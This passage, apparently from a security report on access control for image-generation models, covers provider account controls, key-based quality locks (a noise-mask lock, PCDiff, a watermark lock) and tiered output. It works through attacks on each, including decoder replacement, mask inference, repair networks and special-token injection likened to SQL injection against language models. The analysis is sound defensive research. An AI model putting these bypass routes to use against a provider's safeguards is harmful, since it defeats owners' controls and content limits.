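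More generally, a user who can reach the same model by two routes can make any request that either route allows. Grok's payment rule therefore did little to stop users who could open the standalone app. OpenAI is more cautious, and its approval for one product or access path doesn't automatically apply to another. This may inconvenience legitimate customers, but it avoids opening a route by accident. Resellers add further routes. Cloudflare, for instance, passes requests to Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 models and offers the same tolerance range of 0 to 5. Matching ranges make it easier to apply one policy, though Cloudflare's customers still choose the value themselves.

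The law can also vary by route. In January, Ofcom treated xAI's provision of Grok as a separate question from X's compliance. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. A company could therefore face a legal duty on its social network and a weaker one, or none, in a separate app with the same generator. Vergnolle found a similar gap in X's three annual risk assessment reports under EU law, which did not mention Grok even though it was part of the platform.

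Some users also get past content filters with requests that the filters fail to recognise, and no filter catches every case.

### Revoking a permission

An advantage of a service is that the provider can close an account, replace a stolen API key or tighten a filter without touching the customer's computer. The provider can also cut off a legitimate customer by mistake. In the forum discussion about Imagen 3, one user who had been on Google's approved list found that every API call now failed, and couldn't tell whether Google had withdrawn the permission on purpose.

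A provider can even withdraw a model from everyone. Google's *Imagen से Gemini Nano Banana मॉडल पर माइग्रेट करना*, a migration guide in Hindi, gives 17 August 2026 as the shutdown date for all Imagen models on every Google platform. Nobody can withdraw Stable Diffusion in this way, because thousands of people have copies of its files.

Revocation may take a little time to reach every server. According to OpenAI's refusal message to the unverified user, a new approval takes effect within 15 minutes. Revocation may face a similar delay. It also can't recall pictures the service has already delivered.

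A provider can limit an attacker's attempts by closing accounts after repeated violations. An attacker with unlimited attempts will almost certainly beat a control that fails one time in twenty. If the provider recognises each failed attempt and closes the account after five, the attacker's chance of success falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But twelve accounts allow 60 attempts, which raises the chance above 95%. Those accounts would cost $120 at $10 each, and if each required a different person's passport, the attacker would need passports from twelve people. Payment and identity checks can't reveal anyone's intentions, but they are useful because they make it harder to replace closed accounts.

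CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports that Ofcom will require online services to ban users who generate, upload or share such material, probably from early 2027 if Parliament approves. The ban would achieve little if a service let banned users register again with a new email address.

A service can't apply any of these controls to a copy of the model that runs outside its servers. Black Forest Labs can filter every request to its own API, whatever tolerance the customer chooses. But when someone downloads one of its open models and runs it at home, the company receives no request and has no account to suspend or output to inspect. The same applies to a stolen copy or one whose licence has lapsed. The owner can sue the licensee or withhold the next version, but the old copy will still generate images.

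## Keys required for full image quality

A quality lock protects copies of a model that run where the owner can't supervise them. Anyone who has the files can run the model, but every picture comes out spoiled, whatever the prompt, unless the user supplies a key. No server is involved, so the lock depends entirely on how the owner built the files.

Of two access-control designs from 2025, one changes the noise from which image generation starts, and the other, PCDiff, changes the decoder that produces the final image.

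### A key made of noise

A diffusion model learns to remove one kind of noise. Almost every model uses noise from the standard normal distribution, which has the same variance at every pixel, so anyone can sample suitable starting noise. Tanaka and Nakamura, in *Access Control for Diffusion Models by Random Masking the Covariance* (2025), train a model on a different kind of noise that only the owner and authorised users know how to sample.

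They divide the picture into square blocks of n by n pixels, separately for the red, green and blue channels. Each block receives one of two noise variances at random, either 1/σ² or σ², where σ is a number above 1. The full list of these choices is the mask m, which serves as the key. To draw the noise e, a user draws ordinary Gaussian noise z and multiplies each value by the square root of its mask entry:

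e = √m · z

In the main experiment σ is 3, so the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in a noisy block and 1/3 in a quiet one. Tanaka and Nakamura chose a number and its reciprocal because the two lie on either side of 1, and neural networks behave most stably when their inputs are around plus or minus 1.

Training then proceeds as usual, except that masked noise replaces ordinary noise, and the mask never changes. A key holder needs the mask throughout generation, because the generator adds a little fresh noise after each step except the last, and this noise must be masked too. Someone without the mask would probably use ordinary noise, which the network hasn't learned to remove.

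Each block contributes one bit to the key, so a picture of height H and width W gives a key length of

N = 3 · (H/n) · (W/n)

For example, a 64 × 64 pixel picture divided into 2 × 2 blocks has 32 × 32 blocks in each channel. The key is therefore 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 bits long, which allows 2³⁰⁷² possible masks. With 16 × 16 blocks, the key for the same picture is only 48 bits long, which is short by cryptographic standards, although an attacker would have to generate a picture to test each guess.

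Tanaka and Nakamura tested the lock on a model that generates faces without a prompt. They trained it on 16,000 celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, using blocks of 2 by 2 pixels.

| Mask used for generation | FID | Pictures in which a detector found a face |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.4 | 98.4% |
| Random | 299.7 | 0.9% |
| None (ordinary noise) | Not available | 0.0% |

The FID compares the generated pictures with the training photographs. For the last column, Tanaka and Nakamura ran Google's MediaPipe face detector on 320 pictures from each row, so 0.9% is about three pictures. Without a mask, most pictures were almost a single colour, and they varied too little to calculate an FID.

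The random mask clearly ruined the pictures. But the table has no row for an ordinary model trained on the same photographs, so it doesn't show how much quality a key holder loses.

A second experiment with 3,200 photographs suggests that the lock can reduce image quality even with the correct mask. Tanaka and Nakamura varied σ from 2 to 5 and the block size from 2 to 16, and saw this drop in quality at σ = 5. At σ = 2, the two variances were so close that the detector sometimes found faces in many of the pictures made with a wrong mask. They recommend a σ between 3 and 4.

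Block size had little clear effect on FID, which suggests that an owner can use small blocks to get a longer key. But the detector found more faces under a wrong mask when the blocks were small, because a wrong mask leaves grains of noise as large as a block, and smaller grains hide a face less well.

### Masks that are nearly right

An attacker could make a better guess than a random mask. Each block of a random mask has a 50% chance of matching the true mask, so in the 3,072-bit example about 1,536 blocks would match, with a standard deviation of 28. Almost all random masks would therefore match between 47% and 53% of the blocks, and testing a thousand of them wouldn't show how well a mask that is 90% right would work.

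If the picture improves slightly with every correct block, an attacker could work towards such a near-miss key by flipping one block at a time and comparing pictures made from the same noise z. About 3,072 such tests would recover the whole mask. If a single block has too little effect to notice, the attacker could start by flipping larger groups.

This attack would fail if the pictures stayed equally bad until nearly every block was right. Nobody has measured whether they do. In their conclusion, Tanaka and Nakamura leave the accidental use of similar masks to future work, and a deliberate search would be a harder test than accidental use.

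*Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the mask lock and PCDiff with a new scheme, and describes the wrong keys as differing from the right ones by a single bit. However, its wrong-key FID for the mask lock is 299.68, exactly what Tanaka and Nakamura obtained with a random mask, and its wrong-key figures for PCDiff match the random-key results in the original PCDiff paper. The comparison therefore gives no evidence about near-miss keys for either lock.

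Zhang and colleagues' scheme does include a standard remedy. It encrypts an existing picture by adding key-dependent noise as it converts the picture into a latent, and it passes the key through a hash function before drawing that noise. Changing one bit of a hash function's input completely changes its output, so a key with one wrong bit produces unrelated noise.

The owner of a mask lock could do the same by giving users a short secret and calculating the mask from its hash. This would stop anyone from gradually improving a guess at the secret. An attacker who runs the network directly could still skip the hash and try masks of their own.

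An attacker with the weights might not have to guess at all, because the mask affects how the network behaves. This is an inference from the training formula, and nobody appears to have published such an attack. When the network receives a noisy picture x_t, it has to estimate how much of each pixel's value is noise. The answer should be nearly all of it in a noisy block and much less in a quiet one. If the clean pixel values are centred on zero with variance v, and the noise in a block has variance m, the best estimate based on that pixel alone is g · x_t, where

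g = √(1 − a_t) · m / (a_t · v + (1 − a_t) · m)

Here a_t is the same signal fraction as in ordinary diffusion training. With a_t = 0.5, v = 0.25 and σ = 3, g is about 1.38 in a noisy block and 0.44 in a quiet one. An attacker could feed many noisy pictures to the network, measure how strongly its output follows its input in each block, and sort the blocks into two groups.

A real network also uses neighbouring pixels, which would narrow the gap. But the attacker only has to tell two values apart and can average over thousands of pictures. The measurement also covers every block at once, so a 3,072-bit mask might take little more work to recover than a 48-bit one.

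Someone with the weights could also train the model further on ordinary noise until it no longer needed the mask. In the experiments with 3,200 photographs, models that Tanaka and Nakamura trained from scratch drew detectable faces over 90% of the time in almost every setting. Anyone with a few thousand portraits and a graphics card could probably build a similar model without using the locked one. The lock would be more useful on a large model that an attacker couldn't afford to train.

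In *Access Control for Latent Diffusion Models Using the Covariance Matrix*, Tanaka and Nakamura (2026) extend the idea to latent diffusion, the type of model behind Stable Diffusion. Their newer key is a non-diagonal covariance matrix, so noise values at different positions can depend on each other. An attacker who measured one block at a time would miss these dependencies, but could also measure pairs of positions.

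Both versions build the key into training. In the 2025 design, all authorised users of a model share the same mask, so if one of them leaks it, the owner has to train a new model with a new mask. The leaked mask will still work with copies of the old model.

### A key in the image decoder

PCDiff, by Gai and colleagues, puts the lock in the image decoder and leaves the noise and the denoising network unchanged. An owner can therefore add the lock without retraining the denoising network, the part of the model that takes the most compute to train. The 128-bit key enters the decoder through new parts called fuser layers.

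A fuser layer receives an array of image features F, the decoder's intermediate description of the picture, along with the key K. It first turns the key into a vector V. It then applies a dynamic convolution, which passes a small filter over the features. The vector determines the filter's weights, so a different key gives a different filter. Finally, the layer adds the filtered features to the ones it received:

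V = Embedding(K)

F′ = DynamicConv(F, V) + F

The last term adds the original, unfiltered features to the sum. This helps preserve the picture for a key holder, but it probably also limits the damage from a wrong key.

Gai and colleagues insert copies of the decoder's existing middle blocks and upsampling layers around the fuser layers. Middle blocks process the feature array while it is still small, and upsampling layers enlarge it. After each new upsampling layer, a downsampling layer returns the array to its previous size. They tested three main configurations, each named after its total numbers of middle blocks and upsampling layers. The 8-6 version adds 6 middle blocks and 5 upsampling layers, the 20-4 version adds 18 and 3, and the 20-8 version adds 18 and 7.

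During training, the original layers stay frozen and only the new ones learn. The aim is to make the modified decoder's pictures match those of the original decoder. The training loss is the sum of the mean absolute difference between the pixels and the LPIPS distance:

L = MAE + LPIPS

This loss rewards good images with the right key but has no term for wrong keys. A wrong key degrades the image only because the new layers haven't learned to work with it, and the designers can't directly control how much the image degrades.

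Several of the same researchers had already built a related lock that does train for bad results. Lei, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios*, hide a watermark in the starting noise and connect that noise directly to the decoder. If the watermark is missing, training minimises

‖D_o(z_r) − D_v(z)‖² − λ · ‖D_o(z) − D_v(z)‖²

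where D_o is the original decoder, D_v the modified one, z the picture's latent and z_r random noise. The first term makes the output resemble decoded noise. The minus sign in front of the second term rewards any difference from the proper picture, and the constant λ sets the strength of that reward. Lei and colleagues found that spoiling unauthorised pictures more severely also slightly reduced the quality of authorised ones.

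### What a stranger gets from PCDiff

Gai and colleagues added PCDiff to Stable Diffusion 2.1, generated 500 pictures in each condition, and compared them with the unmodified model's output. They used a random key in the wrong-key condition. In the "no fuser" condition, they deleted the fuser layers but kept the other additions.

| Configuration | Condition | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
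| 8-6 | Right key | 28.0 | 0.908 | 8.5 |
| 8-6 | Wrong key | 24.6 | 0.866 | 36.3 |
| 8-6 | No fuser | 22.2 | 0.834 | 36.7 |
| 20-4 | Right key | 30.1 | 0.910 | 8.5 |
| 20-4 | Wrong key | 25.3 | 0.853 | 34.8 |
| 20-4 | No fuser | 21.5 | 0.822 | 39.4 |
| 20-8 | Right key | 28.4 | 0.878 | 11.3 |
| 20-8 | Wrong key | 22.3 | 0.813 | 44.3 |
| 20-8 | No fuser | 17.3 | 0.732 | 63.8 |

Even the right key changes the picture a little. In the 20-4 version, the typical error is about 8 brightness levels out of 255 with the right key and 14 with a wrong one, a modest difference. Every wrong-key result for PCDiff is closer to its original than the blurred preview that Shi and colleagues designed for trial users, which scored 21.3 decibels and 0.597 on SSIM. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different pictures.

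The sample pictures are consistent with these scores. Gai and colleagues used a random key to generate a cat looking out of a window, and the picture still resembled the normal one, but with visible artefacts and distorted colours. With a wrong mask, Tanaka and Nakamura's model produces no recognisable face.

Whether PCDiff degrades images enough depends on what they are for. Gai and colleagues give no value for the quality threshold an attack must reach. An advertising agency would probably reject odd colours, but someone faking a news photograph for phone screens might not mind them. Averages also don't show how good the best results are, and an attacker can generate a hundred pictures and keep one.

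Like the mask lock's test, the wrong-key test leaves near-miss keys untested, because a random 128-bit key matches the right key in about 64 bits, usually between 53 and 75. An attacker who has the model may also do better by adjusting the vector V directly than by flipping bits of the key. V is a list of ordinary numbers, so the attacker can adjust it by gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks, and the result wouldn't have to correspond to any valid key. Gai and colleagues list keys chosen by an adversary among the threats, but their experiments use only random ones.

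They also tried to repair the damaged pictures with Real-ESRGAN, a program that cleans and sharpens degraded images, but it made little difference. For the 20-8 version without its fuser layers, it lowered the FID from 63.8 to 57.7. For the 20-4 version with a wrong key, it lowered the FID only from 34.8 to 34.1, and the PSNR worsened from 25.3 to 24.1.

Gai and colleagues tried to repair the images with Stable Diffusion 2's inpainting model, which fills in or redraws parts of a picture. They told it to preserve the content and enhance only the fine detail, but it made the images worse, with PSNR falling to between 15.6 and 19.6 and FID rising to between 75 and 114. They conclude that the lock resists attempts to repair the images.

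That conclusion applies only to these two tools, neither of which was trained to undo the particular damage that PCDiff causes. An attacker with the whole model could train a repair network to do this. The attacker would use the model's encoder to turn a photograph into a latent, then run the locked decoder with a wrong key to get a damaged copy, and repeat this to collect as many pairs of original and damaged images as the network needs. Gai and colleagues didn't test such a tool.

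Generating pictures with the lock takes authorised users more time and memory. The average time per batch rises from 6.6 seconds to 7.3 in the 8-6 version and to 10.5 in the two larger ones. Peak memory use grows from 8.1 to about 10 gigabytes. The reported number of parameters rises by 18%, from 1.30 to 1.54 billion, in all three versions. That count may be wrong for some of them, since two versions have three times as many new middle blocks as the other and should be larger.

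### Searching for the original layers

An attacker can also ignore the key and delete layers in different combinations until only the original decoder is left.

With m new middle blocks and n new upsampling layers, Gai and colleagues count

C(m + 2, 2) + (n + 1)³

combinations. The second term covers the decoder's three upsampling stages, with n + 1 candidates for each. Adding the terms assumes that the attacker can solve the two parts separately. If the picture improves only when both parts are right, the terms should be multiplied.

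For the 20-8 version, m is 18 and n is 7. The formula gives 190 + 512 = 702 trials, while multiplying the two terms gives 190 × 512 = 97,280. The times below assume each trial takes one batch at the average speed Gai and colleagues report.

| Configuration | Trials if the parts are separate | Trials if both must be right at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8-6 | 244 (30 minutes) | 6,048 (12 hours) |
| 20-4 | 254 (44 minutes) | 12,160 (36 hours) |
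| 20-8 | 702 (2 hours) | 97,280 (12 days) |

The count grows polynomially, although Gai and colleagues claim it grows exponentially. Adding a nineteenth new middle block raises the first term from 190 to 210, and doubling the new middle blocks from 18 to 36 raises it to 703, less than four times as many. An attacker can also split the search across several graphics cards, and twelve would finish the longest search in the table in about a day.

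In another experiment, Gai and colleagues removed layers from the 8-6 version at random. In some trials they kept just two middle blocks, and the pictures were poor. But only one of the 28 possible pairs is the original, so a random choice will nearly always be wrong. The experiment shows that wrong combinations give bad pictures, which the search already relies on, but it doesn't show that the right combination would also give bad pictures.

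The design also gives the attacker clues that the formula doesn't account for. The standard Stable Diffusion decoder has no downsampling layers, so wherever one appears in PCDiff, an attacker can tell that the upsampling layer before it was added. The frozen layers should also have exactly the same weights as the public Stable Diffusion 2.1 files, so a program could identify every original layer in seconds by comparing the two.

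### Replacing the decoder

An attacker who has the public files doesn't need to repair PCDiff's locked decoder and can replace it with the unlocked one in those files. This works because PCDiff doesn't change the denoising network, so the decoder receives the same latent as in ordinary Stable Diffusion 2.1. The attacker can then generate pictures as usual without knowing the 128-bit key or how the extra layers are arranged.

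The result should be identical to the original model's output, which Gai and colleagues used as the standard for scoring their pictures. By that measure, the attacker would get better pictures than a paying key holder, whose best average was 30.1 decibels. Gai and colleagues assume that the attacker has the full model and may tamper with it, but they don't test this replacement. Zhang and colleagues object that PCDiff works only while the model stays inaccessible, and they include Stable Diffusion 2.1 among the public models in their own experiments.

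Stable Diffusion 2.1 is free, so an owner would have little reason to lock it. They would more likely lock a version fine-tuned to draw, say, architectural plans. But fine-tuning often changes only the denoising network and leaves the decoder as it was. An attacker could then replace the locked decoder with the free original and use the fine-tuned network, which has no lock.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warned of this weakness before PCDiff. In *AquaLoRA*, they noted that watermarks built into a decoder are vulnerable when a clean decoder is public, because anyone with the model's files can replace the watermarked decoder with the clean one.

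If no suitable decoder is public, an attacker may be able to train one. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) describes how to fine-tune a watermarked decoder until its pictures no longer carry the watermark. The same approach should apply to a quality lock. The attacker encodes a photograph, decodes it with the locked decoder, and adjusts the decoder's weights until the result matches the photograph. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the decoder has about a tenth as many parameters as the denoising layers, so there is much less to retrain. A PCDiff attacker would have to repair more damage than someone removing an invisible watermark, and nobody has reported how long the repair would take.

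An owner can make this harder by training a private autoencoder and leaving its encoder out of the files, since generating a picture from text requires only the decoder. The attacker would then have no easy way to produce matching pairs of photographs and latents. However, an owner who has built on someone else's model would have to adapt the denoising network to the new latents, and PCDiff's main attraction is that it does not change that network.

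Training the decoder to give worse pictures without the key doesn't stop an attacker from replacing it either. The lock by Lei and colleagues turns unauthorised pictures into noise, but it is built on Stable Diffusion 2, which has a public decoder. An attacker who loads that decoder never runs the locked one.

Decoder replacement doesn't apply to models such as Tanaka and Nakamura's face model, which produces pixels directly and has no separate decoder. Their lock affects the denoising network, and anyone who could replace that with an equally good one wouldn't need the locked model. Feng and colleagues put their watermark in the denoising network for a similar reason, and some other locks alter that network's existing weights.

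### Why a long key is not enough

An attacker will use the cheapest method that works, so a lock is only as strong as

cost of attack = min(guess the key, repair the picture, remove the lock, replace the part, retrain the model)

A longer key protects only against guessing, and only if the attacker gets no feedback from partly correct keys. Extending PCDiff's key from 128 to 256 bits would square the number of possible keys, but replacing the decoder would take as long as before. The mask lock's key is far longer than PCDiff's, but an attacker who could work out the mask from the network's behaviour would not need to search through the possible masks.

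Zhang and colleagues criticise both locks for lacking a formal security analysis. For their own scheme, they assume that the attacker has all the weights and knows everything except the key. They estimate that an attack would take 3.7 million hours, or about 420 years, for 20 generation steps. This estimate depends on small errors growing exponentially from step to step, which they checked only in a simplified calculation with the network's noise prediction switched off.

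The attackers' problem is also easier because a locked model, unlike an encrypted picture, has to contain most of what they want, which is the ability to make good pictures. To prove the lock secure, its designers would have to show that no change an attacker could practically make to the model releases that ability.

Zhang and colleagues warn against exposing intermediate latents, even with encryption. An attacker who copies one from memory partway through decryption has fewer steps left to undo, and those steps may not hide the picture well enough.

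## One model with three grades of output

The locks by Tanaka and Nakamura and by Gai and colleagues separate users into only two groups, those with the key and those without it. A company that sells subscriptions usually wants a third group, trial users, who should see roughly what the model can do without getting pictures good enough to keep. In *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, Shi and colleagues add a middle grade of output for trial users to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model runs on the provider's server, and reserved words at the start of the prompt determine whether it returns a clear picture, a blurred preview or a black square.

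### A user number in twelve words

Suppose customer number 1,000,000 has a subscription and types "a red fox in snow". The server looks up the account, writes the customer number as 48 binary digits, and cuts it into twelve groups of four:

0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 1111 0100 0010 0100 0000

Each group becomes one reserved word, written as its four digits inside double angle brackets. Four binary digits have 16 possible values, so 16 number words are enough to write all 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) user numbers. A seventeenth reserved word, the trigger, goes in front of the number words. The server then adds the customer's own text at the end.

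| Customer | Prompt that reaches the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Trigger, twelve number words, "a red fox in snow" | A clear picture with the user number hidden in it |
| Trial user | Trigger, "a red fox in snow" | A blurred preview |
| Unregistered visitor | "a red fox in snow" | A black picture |

Removing the twelve number words from the subscriber's prompt therefore produces the preview, and removing the trigger as well produces the black picture. Customers type only the description and never need to see the reserved words.

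Shi and colleagues also tried splitting the hidden number into fewer or more pieces. Four words of 12 bits each need a vocabulary of 4,096 words, and each word appeared so rarely in training that the bits could be read no better than by chance. Forty-eight words of one bit each need a vocabulary of only two, but the long prefix changed the pictures more, and 93.4% of the bits were read correctly. Twelve words gave the best result of the seven versions, with 98.3% read correctly.

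### How the number gets into the picture

Shi and colleagues first train two networks to hide the user number as a watermark. One turns a 48-bit number into a faint pattern Δz that they can add to a latent, and the other reads the number back from the finished picture.

They then teach the denoising network to produce the pattern itself. They mix the same noise into a clean latent z and a marked latent z + Δz. The original network receives the clean mixture and the ordinary prompt, while an adapted copy receives the marked mixture and the prompt with all thirteen reserved words. Training adjusts the copy, along with the embeddings of the reserved words, until both networks predict the same noise. Subtracting each prediction from its mixture gives two estimates of the finished latent, which differ by

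Δz − √((1 − a_t) / a_t) · (ê_copy − ê_original)

where a_t is the signal fraction at step t and each ê is a noise prediction. When the predictions agree, the second term disappears and the difference is exactly Δz. The copy has learned to leave the pattern in the picture instead of removing it as noise.

In the complete system, the reader recovers 97.9% of the bits from an unaltered picture, or about one error per 48-bit number. After common processing such as colour changes, blurring and JPEG compression, it recovers 90.1%, or nearly five errors per number. A picture counts as a match if at least 41 of its 48 bits agree with the user's number, and 99% of unaltered pictures and 82% of processed ones do. Random bits would match less than once in a million comparisons.

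However, the reader is trained to return 48 zeros for unmarked pictures, so the bits it gives for them may not be random. Customer 1,000,000's number has only seven ones in binary, so 48 zeros agree with it in 41 places, exactly enough for a match. A provider that numbers its customers upwards from 1 could therefore blame real people for pictures that never came from its service. Choosing the numbers at random from the full 48-bit range would almost eliminate this risk.

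### How the decoder recognises a tier

A separate small network, TokenParseNet, sets the image quality by reading the prompt and controlling the decoder. The denoising network plays no part in this. TokenParseNet receives the same token numbers as the text encoder but gives them its own embeddings. It also puts an extra token in front of the prompt, and two transformer layers encode in that token which reserved words are present and in what order. A final layer turns the result into three probabilities, q_full, q_preview and q_black.

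These probabilities set the weights of the filters in two added modules, called FeatureControllers. One sits after the decoder's middle block, where the feature array is 64 by 64, and the other after the second upsampling block, where it is 256 by 256. For each module, training produces three lists of filter weights, T_full, T_preview and T_black, and the module uses the mixture

weights = q_full · T_full + q_preview · T_preview + q_black · T_black

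The module applies this filter to the features and adds the result to the original features, much as PCDiff's fuser layers do. If TokenParseNet identifies the tier with certainty, only one list has any effect.

The training gives each tier its own target. Shi and colleagues take a picture, compress it into a latent, and decode the latent with the original decoder. The result is the target y for full access, a blurred copy is the target for the preview, and a black square is the target for no access. For full access, they add the watermark pattern to the latent first. The loss for an output x̂ is

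L = mean |x̂ − y| + LPIPS(x̂, y) + classification error

with the LPIPS term applied only to full access. Unlike PCDiff's designers, the provider can therefore choose what the degraded result looks like. Shi and colleagues also trained versions whose previews were monochrome, had fewer colours or showed only edges.

Every training prompt follows one of the three patterns. A prompt with eleven number words or two triggers fits none of them, but TokenParseNet must still assign it a tier or a mixture of tiers, because the three probabilities have to add up to 1. An attacker may therefore be able to get a clear picture without using the correct pattern. A few lines of ordinary code could check for the exact pattern and reject everything else.

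### What each tier delivers

The clear pictures have a PSNR of 45.1 decibels when measured against the original decoder's output, well above PCDiff's best of 30.1 with a valid key. The previews score 21.3 and the black pictures 6.5.

The score for black pictures measures how far they are from the fox, but not how close they are to black. A picture containing a fox too dark to see would get almost the same score, and a visitor could reveal the fox by raising the brightness. The published examples look black, but measuring how much their pixel values vary would test this directly. A provider can avoid the problem by not generating a picture at all, which also saves computation.

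To get these results, Shi and colleagues had to retrain the convolutional layers in the decoder's middle and upsampling blocks. When they trained only TokenParseNet and the two added modules, full-access output was even closer to the original, at 65.6 decibels, but the preview was less blurred and the "black" pictures weren't uniformly black. Retraining these layers as well lowered full access to about 45 decibels, a loss nobody would see, and made the restrictions stronger.

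A trial user who likes a preview and then subscribes may not get the same fox. The fidelity test gives both decoders the same latent, but in the service a subscriber's prompt has twelve number words that a trial user's lacks. These words affect the denoising and may change the fox's details, even from the same starting noise. The provider could save the preview's latent and decode it at full quality after the customer pays, but the picture wouldn't carry the customer's number because the number words weren't in the prompt when the model made that latent.

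### Restoring a preview

A trial user who doesn't want to pay can try to repair the preview. Shi and colleagues ran four restoration tools on their previews and compared the results with the clear pictures.

| Picture | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, no repair | 21.5 | 0.631 | 0.67 | 104.9 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 21.5 | 0.627 | 0.66 | 110.2 |
| Restormer | 21.5 | 0.628 | 0.68 | 109.3 |
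| SwinIR | 21.9 | 0.637 | 0.57 | 86.1 |
| DiffBIR | 22.5 | 0.642 | 0.55 | 76.1 |

Real-ESRGAN and Restormer achieved almost nothing. DiffBIR (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) did best on all four measures. It first removes the damage and then uses a latent diffusion model to generate the lost detail.

Shi and colleagues describe DiffBIR's gain in PSNR as only 4.39%, but PSNR is measured in decibels, which are logarithmic, so a percentage gain means little. The gain corresponds to a 20% cut in mean squared error. This is still a small improvement, since the typical error falls only from about 21 brightness levels to 19 and the sample pictures remain visibly blurred.

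PSNR is a poor measure of this attack because a thief doesn't need every detail to match the original. In *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, Sun, Yin and Dong (2026) compared Nano Banana 2, Google's general image editor, with DiffBIR and three other restoration tools on damaged photographs. PiSA-SR had the highest average PSNR, 22.7, and Nano Banana 2 had 22.5. But when 20 people rated the results for 20 images, Nano Banana 2 got the highest average score. The viewers rarely marked a picture down for changed colours or invented texture. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025) similarly reports that another Google model trailed specialised tools in pixel accuracy but did very well on visual quality.

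In the test by Sun and colleagues, DiffBIR averaged a PSNR of 21.9, slightly lower than on the previews, but its LPIPS was 0.27, about half the 0.55 it scored on the previews. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different pictures, but it suggests that a sharp picture and a blurred one can both have a PSNR of about 22, and that the previews were unusually hard for DiffBIR. The results are therefore evidence that these four tools fail, but they give little evidence of how an editor like Nano Banana 2 or a tool made for this blur would do.

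### A restorer trained on the same blur

As with PCDiff, an attacker could train a repair network on pairs of clear and damaged pictures. Anyone with the model's files could easily make each pair by decoding the same latent twice, once with the reserved words for full access and once with only the trigger. Shi and colleagues plan to publish those files once a journal accepts their paper. A trial user without the files could estimate the blur from a few previews and apply a similar blur to ordinary photographs to make pairs.

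Research on blurred faces suggests that this training would help. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) trained networks to reverse the blur in blurred photographs of 4,500 celebrities, then tested them on 300 others. Face-recognition software identified more people after the networks had processed the photographs than after off-the-shelf deblurring, though still fewer than in the clear photographs. The networks did worse the more the blur in the test differed in strength, in either direction, from the blur in training.

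Todt and colleagues measured whether software could recognise a face, which is an easier goal than making a picture that someone would pay for. A blur also removes some detail for good. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation s reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every P pixels to the fraction

exp(−2π²s² / P²)

Suppose s is 5 pixels. Stripes 40 pixels apart keep 73% of their contrast, which a trained network could probably restore. Stripes 10 pixels apart keep only 0.7%, so a contrast of 50 brightness levels shrinks to about a third of one level and mostly vanishes when the service rounds the pixel values. The network would recover the shape of the fox but would have to generate new detail for its fur.

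### Using the preview as a guide

A trial user can also give the preview to another generator. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Controlnet* offers an add-on that takes a prompt and a blurred picture and generates a new, sharp picture that follows both. The trial user already has the prompt and can use the preview as the blurred picture. The add-on is free for non-commercial work by individuals and for commercial work by businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue. In *ControlNets for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, Stability AI advertises it for enlarging pictures to very high resolution while staying close to the original.

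Shi and colleagues didn't test this attack. The new fox would differ in detail, but it would keep the composition the user chose from the provider's previews, and it wouldn't carry the provider's watermark. The newer generator might also produce a better fox than the locked Stable Diffusion 1.5.

A provider can make this attack less useful by blurring the preview more, but customers then see less of what they would be buying. Some of the other preview styles look weaker than the blur. A monochrome preview keeps all the fine detail and lacks only the colours, which editing software can add. An edge preview is similar to the guides that another free add-on from Stability AI uses. The restoration tests covered only the blurred version.

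### Removing the control modules

In a further test, Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker has broken into the system and can change how the model runs. The attacker removes TokenParseNet and the two FeatureControllers to try to restore the original decoder. The pictures come out blurred for all three kinds of prompt, because the decoder's retrained layers were trained to work with those modules. An unregistered visitor even benefits slightly, getting a blurred picture instead of a black one. The published results are sample pictures without scores.

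This test shows that retraining the decoder's layers was worthwhile. If the team had trained only the added modules, the original layers would have stayed as they were, and deleting the modules would have restored normal pictures.

But instead of repairing the controlled decoder, an attacker can load the public Stable Diffusion 1.5 decoder, as with PCDiff, and should get clear pictures even from prompts without any reserved words. Shi and colleagues write that the original decoder can turn the adapted model's latents into pictures about as good as the original model's, with a readable watermark. Training the controlled decoder afterwards doesn't change the denoising network, so this remains true of the finished system. Their fidelity test also relies on this, since they scored each tier against clear reference pictures made by decoding the same latents with the original decoder, even when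 the prompt had no reserved words.

Someone with that much access can also add the thirteen reserved words to the prompt, or set q_full to 1, without changing the decoder. In their conclusion, Shi and colleagues suggest moving the access control into the denoising network for stronger protection.

### Why the reserved words are not a password

PCDiff's 128-bit key has only one correct value, whereas all 2⁴⁸ possible values of the twelve number words give full access. Shi and colleagues state that each word may stand for any four bits, since the words have to encode the requesting customer's number. TokenParseNet checks that the words are present and in the right places, but not that the number belongs to a subscriber. A stranger who knows the pattern can therefore get full access without guessing, for example by writing the word for zero twelve times.

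The tiers are therefore safe only if customers can't put reserved words into the prompt themselves. If the server passes on their text unchanged, a trial user can type twelve number words before "a red fox in snow", and the server will add the trigger in front, completing a full-access prompt. An unregistered visitor can do the same by typing the trigger as well.

Shi and colleagues avoid this case by defining the customer's text as a caption that contains no reserved words and having the provider assemble the prompt. They don't describe a step that removes reserved words from what the customer types. They test two attacks on access, one that repairs previews and one that removes the control modules, but neither involves a customer who types reserved words.

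Ordinary tokenizer software may not provide that step. In Hugging Face's widely used tokenizer software, typed text that matches a special token becomes that token by default, according to the manual, *Utilities for Tokenizers*. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares the same behaviour in language models to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

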